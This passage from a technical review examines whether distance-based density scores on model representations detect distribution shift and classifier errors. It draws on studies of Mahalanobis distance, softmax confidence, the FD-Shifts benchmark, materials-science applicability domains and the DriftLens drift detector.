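where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible $\mathcal{H}$ is. For linear classifiers on 512 coordinates, $d$ is 513. With $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term is about 4 for 10,000 inputs and still 0.49 for a million. Error rates can't exceed 1, so at realistic sample sizes the theorem is useful mainly for showing what error under shift depends on.

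Even with unlimited data, the theorem gives only an upper limit. A large divergence means some pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagrees much more or much less often on the new data. The deployed classifier need not be in that pair, and its error rate may not have changed.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of the first of two features. The positive class is a Gaussian cloud centred on (2, 0), with variance 1 in each direction. The negative class is its mirror image at (−2, 0), and each class makes up half the data. The classifier misclassifies a positive input when the first feature falls below zero, two standard deviations below its mean, which happens 2.3% of the time.

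Next, we move the positive class. The AUROC column below shows how well distance from the old class mean separates moved inputs from unmoved ones.

| Move of the positive class | Mean squared distance to its old mean | AUROC of the distance | Error on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.50 | 2.3% |
| 10 units along the second feature | 102 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| 1 unit towards the boundary | 3 | 0.61 | 15.9% |
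| 1 unit away from the boundary | 3 | 0.61 | 0.1% |

The distance detects the harmless ten-unit move perfectly but barely detects the one-unit move that multiplies the error by seven. It is also the same whether the class moves towards the boundary or away from it, although moving away nearly eliminates the errors. A test on the mean of a large batch would easily detect both one-unit moves, but the size of the change would not show which one increased the error.

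The Ben-David bound has the same weakness. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all linear classifiers, half the divergence is 0.50 and $\lambda$ is about 0.03 for the ten-unit move, so the theorem limits the overall error to 56%. The actual error is 2.3%. For the move towards the boundary, half the divergence is 0.19 and $\lambda$ is about 0.10, so the limit is 31%. The actual error is 9.1%. Both limits hold, but they rank the two shifts in the wrong order.

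*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a general version of this for the Mahalanobis distance. If the familiar and unfamiliar data are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC of a detector fitted only on familiar data depends on the length of the shift in standard deviations, not on its direction. In the example, measuring movement only along the first feature would fix the problem, but the monitor would then provide little information beyond the classifier's own confidence.

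### Near or far, right or wrong

An input can be near the training data or far from it, and the model can get it right or wrong, so there are four combinations.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the training data** | Most familiar inputs | Feature collapse, concept drift, ambiguous inputs |
| **Far from the training data** | Movement in directions the model ignores, or a learned rule that still works | A region where training left the answer open |

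Density scores work when most inputs are either familiar and predicted correctly or unfamiliar and predicted wrongly (the top left and bottom right cells). There are also mechanisms that put inputs in each of the other two cells.

A representation can become unfamiliar without changing the classifier's output. A classifier's last layer usually computes each class score as a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. With ten classes and 512 coordinates, the differences between the scores depend on at most nine directions. Movement in the remaining 503 doesn't change any class probability, but it can increase the Mahalanobis distance without limit. This helps explain why Kamoi and Kobayashi could detect OOD images with directions that were almost useless for classification.

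**Far inputs that the model handles well.** Sometimes a shift does affect the directions that the model uses, and the rule it learned still gives the right answer, as when the positive class moved away from the boundary. Changes of style may be another case. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, graded images by how far their content and their style lay from ImageNet's. On computer-generated pictures, many detectors raised more alarms as the style became more extreme, for example in pictures that imitated cut paper. A papercut dog is still a dog, and a good classifier might well recognise it. (They measured detection and not the classifier's errors, so some of these alarms may have been deserved.)

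**Feature collapse.** A network can also give an unfamiliar input almost the same representation as a familiar one. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that classifiers can do better on their training data by discarding much of the input, which may include what made the new input different. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty part of the plane landed on top of one of the classes, so no density score on those representations could have flagged it.

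Under **concept drift**, the inputs don't change, so the divergence is zero and only $\lambda$ reflects the change. If an organisation relabels a tenth of its cases, any fixed classifier must be wrong on each of those cases under either the old label or the new one, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.1. If every label flips, $\lambda$ is 1, and a classifier that was perfect before is now always wrong.

### What Li and colleagues found

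Li and colleagues make the strongest critique of density scores as OOD detectors. They mostly test on images from classes the model has no label for, so when a detector misses one of these images, it also misses an error.

Li and colleagues took four vision models trained on ImageNet and three sets of OOD images: textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each combination of model and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and OOD representations, which an ordinary monitor never gets. On held-out examples from the harder OOD sets, even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two groups. They argue that no other method based on those features will either, and they call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 irreducible error. This is an approximation,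 since a nonlinear classifier might separate groups that a linear one can't.

A second experiment measured how much irrelevant directions worsen detection. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the familiar and OOD representations combined, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. So the representations often contained the useful information, but irrelevant directions obscured it in the full distance.

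An operator can't choose directions this way, because doing so requires the OOD images. Directions chosen for one shift also don't work for others. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD significantly worsened detection of the textures and of the plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel unhelpful directions using only familiar data, improved the transformers' detection of ImageNet-OOD little or not at all.

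Their simplest test shows feature collapse in a real classifier. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to represent what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the dogs' representations overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Every prediction it made for a dog was wrong, but the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

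A better density estimate need not help either. Suppose that familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2. A score based on the exact density of the familiar data treats −2 and +2 alike, and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. Li and colleagues point out that a badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, reaches 0.92 because its density falls from left to right. They saw the same effect on ImageNet features. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with a spherical one, the model fitted familiar data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

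Not knowing the direction hurts detection much more in some cases than in others. Balachandran compared detectors fitted on familiar data with a supervised classifier that used labelled examples of how a model's representations respond to small disturbances inside the network. The supervised classifier's lead in AUROC was 0.001 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, and mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 when the OOD class was similar to the familiar ones. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, it was 0.29. Long and colleagues found that most detectors improved greatly as the content of the images moved further from ImageNet's. Density scores may therefore be adequate for detecting gross novelty but poor at detecting a new class that resembles an old one.

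Some reported failures also come from faulty tests. One detector in Balachandran's study scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a class of documents, far below chance, because the supposedly unseen class had been part of the training data. Retraining without that class raised the score to 0.911. The dog result doesn't have this flaw, since the network never trained on dogs.

### Can better features or combined scores fix this?

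One remedy for feature collapse is to train the network so that it roughly preserves distances. Mukhoti and colleagues state the condition as

$$K_L\, d(x, x') \le d\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le K_U\, d(x, x').$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper one stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps. The usual method uses residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their own input. If $g$ changes by at most $c < 1$ per unit of distance between inputs, two inputs leave the block at least $1 - c$ times as far apart as they entered it. Spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of a layer, can keep $c$ small.

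The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. At $c = 0.9$, ten blocks could still shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most work of this kind lets $c$ exceed 1 because the results are better, which removes the guarantee. The paper also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, residual blocks must preserve distances between smoothed versions of their inputs, so differences in fine detail can still disappear.

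Constraining the features seems to help with OOD detection. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two models that estimate uncertainty from a network's features, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD inputs. With the constraint, AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one model and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other, though the constrained models also used a different network design, which may explain part of the gain. On the same datasets, Mukhoti and colleagues reached 0.979 with one Gaussian per class on constrained features, compared with 0.944 for the entropy of an ordinary network's class probabilities. The gap was smaller (0.913 against 0.894) when the OOD inputs came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like CIFAR-10's.

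But preserving distance may worsen the opposite problem, where harmless changes look far away, because a network that keeps more of the input also keeps more that is irrelevant to the answer. Postels and colleagues found that features carry extra information that makes them a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct, even when they detect OOD inputs well. They also suspect that distance between raw images, which the constraint preserves, means little.

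Li and colleagues object to the idea behind distance-preserving training, that epistemic uncertainty is the right thing to measure, though they don't discuss the training itself. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, no uncertainty about a model's weights would remain, yet OOD inputs would still exist. When they fitted a final layer that estimates its own uncertainty, its OOD detection got worse as they added training data. This objection seems weaker against density scores, because a region that familiar inputs never reach stays empty no matter how much familiar data one collects.

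Richer features are another possible remedy. A network pretrained on much more varied data is more likely to learn what separates dogs from cats, and Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps, but progress on the hard cases was slow. Even the largest model in their comparison, pretrained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six standard scores remained below the oracle. Some of the models that improved most had pretraining data that included the collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so the OOD images were less novel to them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) also reports results that contradict the common assumption that greater accuracy on familiar data reliably brings better detection. It tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models that share one architecture but differ in training.

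Combining a density score with the model's confidence looks promising because the two can fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to the top class probability, which helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two OOD sets. No combination of the two scores can separate a dog from a cat if both have the same representation, because the density score depends only on the representation and the last layer computes the class probabilities from it too.

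A more direct approach is to train a representation in which only harmful changes show up. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) do this for physical systems such as pendulums and power grids, where outside conditions determine whether the system stays within safe limits. They train an encoder on past conditions and the behaviour that followed, penalising it more heavily for understating unsafe behaviour and encouraging it to spread the representations evenly. Their test signals that unsafe behaviour has become too common if the representations of new conditions are spread unevenly enough.

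The statistical guarantee assumes label shift in latent space, meaning that the proportions of safe and unsafe conditions can change but the distribution of representations within each group stays the same. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption, the test's decisions stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin. Training the encoder also requires records of how the system behaved.

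## Do density scores pick out the inputs a model gets wrong?

*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) tests the same density score on OOD detection and error detection in medical images, and reports very different results for the two tasks.

### Rulers and annotations

One study sorted photographs of skin lesions by whether they contained a ruler, and breast ultrasound images by whether they contained written annotations. The networks trained only on images without these artefacts. The artefacts therefore introduced a covariate shift, changing the image but not the correct diagnosis. The tests used 250 skin images with rulers, 228 ultrasound images with annotations, and a held-out tenth of the clean images.

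Twelve of the 16 methods used the network's output layer. The other four, including the Mahalanobis distance, used hidden layers. The table compares that distance with softmax confidence, the probability the network assigns to its top class. All figures are AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

| Images | Network | Finding artefacts: softmax | Finding artefacts: Mahalanobis | Finding errors: softmax | Finding errors: Mahalanobis |
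|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin | VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound | ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound | VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better than softmax at finding artefacts but worse at finding wrong diagnoses. On the skin images with ResNet18, the gap for wrong diagnoses was only 0.019, which could be noise in a test with fewer than 400 images. On the ultrasound images, that gap was 0.10 or more, and the Mahalanobis distance barely beat guessing. Softmax wasn't good either, ranking a wrong diagnosis as more doubtful than a right one only about two times in three.

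Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the distance in early layers because rulers are easiest to detect there. Those layers may contain little about the diagnosis, but that does not seem to explain this weakness, because Anthony and Kamnitsas report it for every layer they used.

To find out why softmax missed the artefacts, they edited all 478 images by hand, covering each ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. Comparing the two versions showed that an artefact could raise the network's confidence to a level typical of familiar images. This may happen because the artefact resembles a pattern that appeared with a particular diagnosis in the training data.

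### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) had already made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers images of wild animals photographed by automatic cameras, tissue slides, everyday objects and house numbers. It includes unshifted test images, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, new varieties of known classes (such as a breed of ape missing from training), and entirely new classes.

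FD-Shifts measures what would happen if an operator used a score to decide which predictions to accept. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. Suppose we sort $N$ predictions from most to least trusted and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. The area under the risk–coverage curve is then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k,$$

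and lower is better. Take four predictions, one of them wrong. If the score trusts the wrong one least, the risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If it trusts the wrong one most, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, even if the score ranks its errors no better.

Jaeger and colleagues tested one density score, the Mahalanobis distance in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares it with softmax confidence from the same type of network. AURC values are multiplied by 1,000.

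| Familiar data | Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | No shift | 86.1 | 188 |
| Tissue slides | New varieties of known classes | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | No shift | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers | New classes (digits left out of training) | 147 | 124 |

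The distance did worse than softmax on all six unshifted test sets and on all six tests in which the images changed but the classes didn't. On CIFAR-100 with new varieties, for example, an operator using the distance would have accepted wrong answers more than twice as often as one using softmax, averaged over all thresholds.

It did better on most of the tests with new classes. In those tests, detecting the shift is the same task as detecting errors, because every image from a new class counts as an error and the benchmark leaves out the model's mistakes on familiar images.

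None of the published methods in the comparison beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts. Jaeger and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons had probably underrated softmax. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic may round its top probability to exactly 1, so its most confident answers all tie. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the transformer's predictions, and switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

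AURC has since drawn criticism, partly because it gives heavy weight to the few most trusted predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes AUGRC, a replacement designed to reduce this bias towards low coverage. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) explains that AUGRC averages the chance that a prediction is both accepted and wrong. In the four-prediction example, AUGRC would be 0.25 if the wrong answer were the most trusted, compared with 0.52 for AURC. Both would be 0.06 if it were the least trusted. Switching to AUGRC would shrink some of the gaps in the table but seems unlikely to reverse them, since Anthony and Kamnitsas reached a similar conclusion with AUROC.

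### Newer models

In the four years since FD-Shifts, studies have compared error detectors on larger pretrained models. Two of these studies use CLIP, which labels a photograph with the class name that matches it best.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) found that softmax confidence consistently beat well-known OOD scores at finding CLIP's mistakes on fine-grained classes. The OOD scores are based on how well the image matches each class name, so this is not a direct test of density. Adding a score for how similar the image is to other images in latent space significantly improved error detection, whether the representations came from CLIP or from either of two other networks. CLIP classifies by comparing images with text, so comparing images with each other probably adds information that the softmax score lacks.

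Training on examples of a model's mistakes also helps detect them. *ViLU* (2025) reports that, in tests on CLIP across 13 datasets, methods that learn from data detected errors better than untrained scores. Its own method trains directly on CLIP's right and wrong answers, so it isn't a density score.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, November 2026) repeats the basic comparison in a small test on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy. The task was to pick out the model's 708 errors on 10,000 unshifted test images. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance from the centre of the predicted class. The distance was far better than guessing, but softmax confidence did better still and required no extra computation. The study used one network and one training run, and its distance measure was deliberately simple, ignoring correlations between coordinates.

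### Displaced, confident and wrong

Softmax confidence is the best available score, but it can still fail badly under heavy shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures, half of them geospatial foundation models pretrained on such imagery. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on each one's representations. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five strengths.

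Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Most of the models stayed overconfident. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions normally raises the accuracy of the rest, but this benefit fell to about zero as the corruption got worse.

Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far each picture's representation moved when they corrupted it, and compared this displacement with the classifier's confidence and correctness. Confidence fell only slightly as displacement grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.07 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and −0.17 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On average, 9.9% of test samples were displaced by more than the median, received a confidence above 0.9, and were misclassified. This share was 14% for the satellite and aerial encoders and 6% for the photograph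 encoders.

An alarm based on displacement might catch these errors, all of which a confidence threshold would miss. But an alarm set at the median displacement would flag half of all samples, five times the 9.9%, and how useful it would be depends on how many of the other flagged samples were also wrong. An operator also can't measure this displacement without a clean copy of each picture.

A further problem is that encoders with more stable representations were not more reliable under corruption. Lehmann and colleagues measured stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when the points keep the same arrangement relative to one another and falls as the arrangement changes. CKA stayed at about 0.82 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and fell to 0.61 for the others. Yet the first group lost slightly more accuracy and became more overconfident. In all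 15 combinations of corruption and strength, encoders whose representations changed less tended to have a larger rise in calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy. The median rank correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 were statistically significant.

An operator who took small drift as a sign of safety would therefore often have trusted the wrong encoder. The classifier may be unable to lower its confidence if the representation hardly changes when the picture gets worse. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since the drift analysis used a single training run and the two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size. Panopticon's representation changed little, yet it was the least overconfident encoder.

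### Where distance does track error

The results are better in chemistry and materials science, where models usually predict a number. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, fitted a kernel density estimate to the features that describe each training material, and computed

$$d = 1 - \frac{\hat p(x)}{\max_i \hat p(x_i)}.$$

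A material in the densest part of the training data has $d = 0$. The kernel drops to zero beyond a fixed distance, so a material with no training examples within that distance has $d = 1$. The density is computed from input features, but the same reasoning applies to latent vectors.

The tests covered four types of model on four sets of materials data and one synthetic set, and partly used clusters of data left out of training. A prediction counted as reliable if its error was smaller than the average distance of the true values from their mean. In all 20 combinations of model and data, the density-based score $d$ separated reliable from unreliable predictions better than chance. A random filter's area under the precision–recall curve equals the share of reliable predictions. The area for $d$ exceeded that baseline by between 0.08 (0.70 against 0.62, for one model of superconductors) and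 0.48 (0.96 against 0.48, for one model of how atoms diffuse through metals).

Averaging the error over groups of predictions with similar $d$ gave much cleaner results, with perfect separation in 16 of the 20 combinations. Schultz and colleagues warn that this partly reflects how they formed the groups and that they may have overfitted the threshold. The clearer pattern is still plausible, because a single prediction in a sparse region can be right by luck, and averaging over many such predictions reduces the effect of luck.

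For single predictions, $d$ worked as a coarse signal. In 18 of the 20 combinations the best threshold was 1.00 to two decimal places, so the filter mostly rejected materials with almost no training data around them. The filter was much better at finding large errors than small ones. On the synthetic data with a random forest, 93% of the predictions that passed the filter were reliable by the original standard, but only 19% were when Schultz and colleagues required errors 100 times smaller. They also note that the density estimate could fail with a very large number of features, which is a concern for latent vectors with hundreds of coordinates.

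A coarse filter can be enough when losing the rejected cases does little harm. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used the same method on more than ten million candidate surfaces, looking for ones that release electrons very easily or hold them very tightly. They discarded every prediction with $d$ above 0.97 before running detailed simulations. Losing a few good candidates matters little when so many remain, but a hospital can't discard patients this way.

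Latent distance itself has also had positive results. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) describes the usual method, which averages the distance from a new structure's last-layer representation to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Conformal prediction then uses known errors on separate data to turn this distance into an error range.

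*Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) compared latent distance with a stronger baseline, the disagreement within an ensemble of models, for estimating the error in a structure's predicted energy after it has settled into a stable shape. Latent distance beat the ensembles and the other methods, but the choice of latent space made a large difference. Distances between atoms' representations worked better than distances between those of whole structures, and the representations had to stay the same when the structure was rotated. The latent space of an older, less accurate model predicted a newer model's errors better than the newer model's own latent space did.

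### Why regression may be different

A regression error can grow steadily with distance from the training data, while a classifier makes an error only when an input falls on the wrong side of a boundary. Suppose the true value is $y = x^2$, and a model trained only on data close to $x = 1$ fits the line $2x - 1$. The last column shows whether the same line would correctly answer the yes-or-no question of whether $y$ is above zero.

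| $x$ | Distance from the training data | True value | Prediction | Error in the number | Yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.01 | Right |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.36 | Wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Right |

Distance from the training data ranks the errors in the predicted number perfectly, but it is a poor guide to which yes-or-no answers are wrong. The only wrong answer is closer to the training data than two of the right ones. The prediction itself is a better guide, since the wrong answer comes from −0.2, the value closest to the boundary at zero. Softmax confidence also uses closeness to the boundary.

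A standard regression model outputs one number with no estimate of its uncertainty, so the only alternatives to a distance score are methods that need more computation, such as ensembles. This may explain part of the difference between the two fields, although no study here compares regression and classification on the same data.

Distance also fails in regression if the true value jumps. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) describes activity cliffs, where a small change to a molecule greatly changes its biological effect. A molecule across such a cliff from its neighbours in the training data has a large error even though it is close to them. *LTAU-FF* (2024) estimates errors in simulated forces between atoms from the errors of nearby training points. Its estimates became less accurate far from the training data, where the neighbours'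 errors are no longer a good guide. There, a large distance still shows that an input is unfamiliar, but it is a poor estimate of how wrong the prediction is.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Tests of error detection overlook some correct predictions that an operator should worry about. Suppose a network correctly labels a lesion "not a mole", but only because there is a ruler in the image. Because the label is correct, a score does better on the test if it rates the prediction as reliable. If doctors later start placing rulers beside ordinary moles, the network will make errors even though it hasn't changed.

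Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify these cases because they had a version of every image without its artefact. They filtered a VGG16 network's predictions by softmax confidence, using a threshold set on held-out familiar images. Filtering made the accepted predictions more accurate, but among the accepted images with artefacts, it also raised the share of predictions that were right only because of the artefact. Part of softmax's apparent ability to detect errors therefore came from accepting these predictions.

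This is the best argument for using density scores on classifiers. It is also where a single-image score comes closest to early warning, because it can raise an alarm while the model's predictions are still correct. The Mahalanobis filter removed more of the images with artefacts. However, it can't distinguish images where the ruler determined the prediction from images where it had no effect, so it raises false alarms on the second kind. The predictions it accepted were sometimes less accurate than the unfiltered ones, both on clean images and on those with artefacts.

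Some false alarms from OOD detectors may be useful by accident. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, report that the failures of every OOD detector they tested were concentrated on familiar images that the model had misclassified. Flagging one of these images as OOD is a mistake, but it still directs attention to a wrong answer.

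### Using both signals

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend two filters in sequence. The first rejects images that are unfamiliar by Mahalanobis distance, and the second rejects those for which the network's confidence is low. In their tests, the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on artefacts, but more images were rejected. If each filter alone rejected a quarter of familiar images, the two together would reject between 25% and 50% of them, and about 44% if they acted independently. A clinic that planned for a specialist to review a quarter of its scans might not be able to review nearly half.

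Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested the same idea on a standard set of OOD benchmarks, accepting a prediction only if it passed both an OOD threshold and a confidence threshold. Using two scores instead of one gave clear gains when the OOD images were very different from the familiar ones, but only marginal gains when they were similar. On their main measure, two scores can never do worse than one, because it uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data and either threshold can be set low enough to reject nothing. An operator has no such guarantee, because both thresholds have to be fixed in advance.

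The alternative is to merge the signals into one number. *CORE* (2026) adds a confidence score to a score for the part of the representation that the classifier's last layer doesn't use. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.30 to 0.40), so each could catch OOD inputs that the other missed. This result is about OOD detection, though, and merging signals can make error detection worse.

In Gogulapati's test, combining softmax confidence with the entropy of the class probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.924, and adding feature distance as a third signal reduced it to 0.881. The weights came from a logistic regression fitted on 1,000 images with only 76 errors, and fitting probabilities well doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Gogulapati also set thresholds that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions. When 1,000 labelled images were used to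 set the thresholds, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-signal score accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the three-signal score could meet the guarantee.

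## Does drift in incoming data forecast a loss of accuracy?

A distance may be informative over thousands of predictions even if it is a poor guide to any single one, as the averaged results in materials science suggest. Measuring drift also requires no labels, so developers hope to use it as an early warning.

As with the bank's loans, a drift alarm can come a year before anyone can measure a loss of accuracy, but after the model has started making extra errors. The operator can then stop using the model or pay for a faster check.

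A drift alarm can usually warn of a loss of accuracy in advance only if the loss builds up gradually. Suppose a news classifier labels every article correctly until a new topic appears that it has no label for. The topic's share of the articles grows by one percentage point a week, and the operator tolerates an error rate of 10%. The error rate passes that limit in week 11, so a detector that fires once 5% of the articles have changed gives six weeks' notice. If the topic levels off at 8%, the same alarm is false because the error rate stays below the limit. If the topic jumps to 40% overnight, no detector can give advance notice.

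### What DriftLens detects

DriftLens is a drift detector for classifiers of text, images and sound. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, describe how it works:

1. Run the training data through the classifier and save one layer's representations. Reduce them to the 150 directions in which they vary most.
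2. Fit one Gaussian to all the representations, and another to each group that the classifier assigned to the same class (with 75 directions per class).
3. Draw 10,000 random windows from held-out test data, each the same size as the live windows, and compute the Fréchet distance of each from the training data. Discard the largest 1% of these distances. The largest one left is the threshold.
4. Fit the same Gaussians to each live window, and report drift if a distance exceeds its threshold.

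The reduction in step 1 is necessary because a window of 500 inputs can't determine a full covariance matrix for 768 coordinates. The distances for each class help show what has changed. When a classifier trained only on forests, glaciers, mountains, buildings and streets received pictures of the sea, the distances rose most for glaciers and mountains, probably because the classifier gave the sea pictures those labels.

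Greco and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. Without labels, though, DriftLens can detect only changes in the inputs.

The DriftLens evaluation covered 17 combinations of classifier and data. In many of these, the drifted inputs came from a class missing from training, and in others they were blurred pictures or voices with unfamiliar accents. The test windows contained either no drifted inputs or 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. Each detector's score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on windows with and without drift, so a detector that always fires scores zero. DriftLens scored higher than four standard tests, including MMD, in 15 of the 17 cases. On the larger datasets it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the next best. It needed at most 0.2 seconds per window.

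These scores measure whether a detector notices changed data. A window counted as drifted if it contained any drifted inputs, whatever they did to the classifier's accuracy. Greco and colleagues describe the threshold as the largest distance that doesn't compromise performance, but their procedure sets it from unshifted windows and never uses accuracy. (By contrast, one of the two tests that Betthauser proposed draws its boundary from a performance criterion.)

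A classifier misclassifies every input from a class missing from its training data, so we can calculate how much this kind of drift lowers accuracy. The table gives some of DriftLens's results from an earlier version of the paper by Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), which has the same title. Each figure is the share of windows for which DriftLens raised an alarm.

| Classifier | Drifted inputs | Window size | No drift | 5% drifted | 10% drifted | 15% drifted |
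|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | New topic (science and technology) | 500 | 1% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Newsgroup topics | New topic (recreation) | 1,000 | 1% | 7% | 53% | 98% |
| Landscapes | New class (sea) | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Speaker's gender | New accents | 2,000 | 16% | 42% | 75% | 95% |

The landscape classifier's error rate would rise from about 10% to about 14.5% if 5% of the pictures showed the sea, but DriftLens flagged none of the windows with that share. On the news articles, DriftLens would usually have caught a loss of the same size. The distance that triggers an alarm therefore corresponds to a different loss of accuracy in each application, and an operator without labels doesn't know how large that loss is.

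Larger windows help to detect small shifts, but they can also cause harmless differences to trigger false alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a rival detector, compares the distribution of each coordinate separately. On the picture classifier that later received blurred images, its false-alarm rate on unblurred ones was 7% with windows of 250 pictures, 35% with 500 and 89% with 1,000. The likely reason is that the test compared new pictures with training pictures, which a network represents slightly differently because it has been fitted to them. Larger windows made this difference statistically significant. DriftLens sets its threshold by comparing held-out data with training data, so the threshold allows for the difference, and its false-alarm rate in the largest windows was 8%.

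### The Delft thesis and its 87-day lead

*Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025), a Delft thesis, compares drift with accuracy over time. Bruin sorted about 110,000 Amazon fashion reviews by date, trained a recommendation model called DeepFM on the early ones to predict whether a review was positive, and ran it on the later ones, up to 2023.

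The thesis compares two kinds of drift score. Vector scores measure how far new representations lie from a running average of earlier ones. Distribution scores measure how much each coordinate's histogram has changed and average the results. On average, the vector scores crossed a warning threshold of 0.25 about 87 days before the model's AUROC began to fall. The distribution scores crossed it 34 days after the fall had begun.

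If this result held up, it would be early warning in the full sense, because the alarm came before accuracy fell, not just before the labels arrived. There are several reasons to doubt the result.

The thesis presents the data as coming from a deployed recommendation system, but they are public reviews that Bruin replayed through the model. The changes in the reviews may well be real, but the AUROC mostly shows a single long decline, from about 0.99 in 2020 to about 0.62 in 2022 and 2023. Almost any quantity that rose steadily from 2020 onwards would have preceded this decline. Bruin also averages the lead time over "all performance degradation events" without saying how many there were or how to date their onsets.

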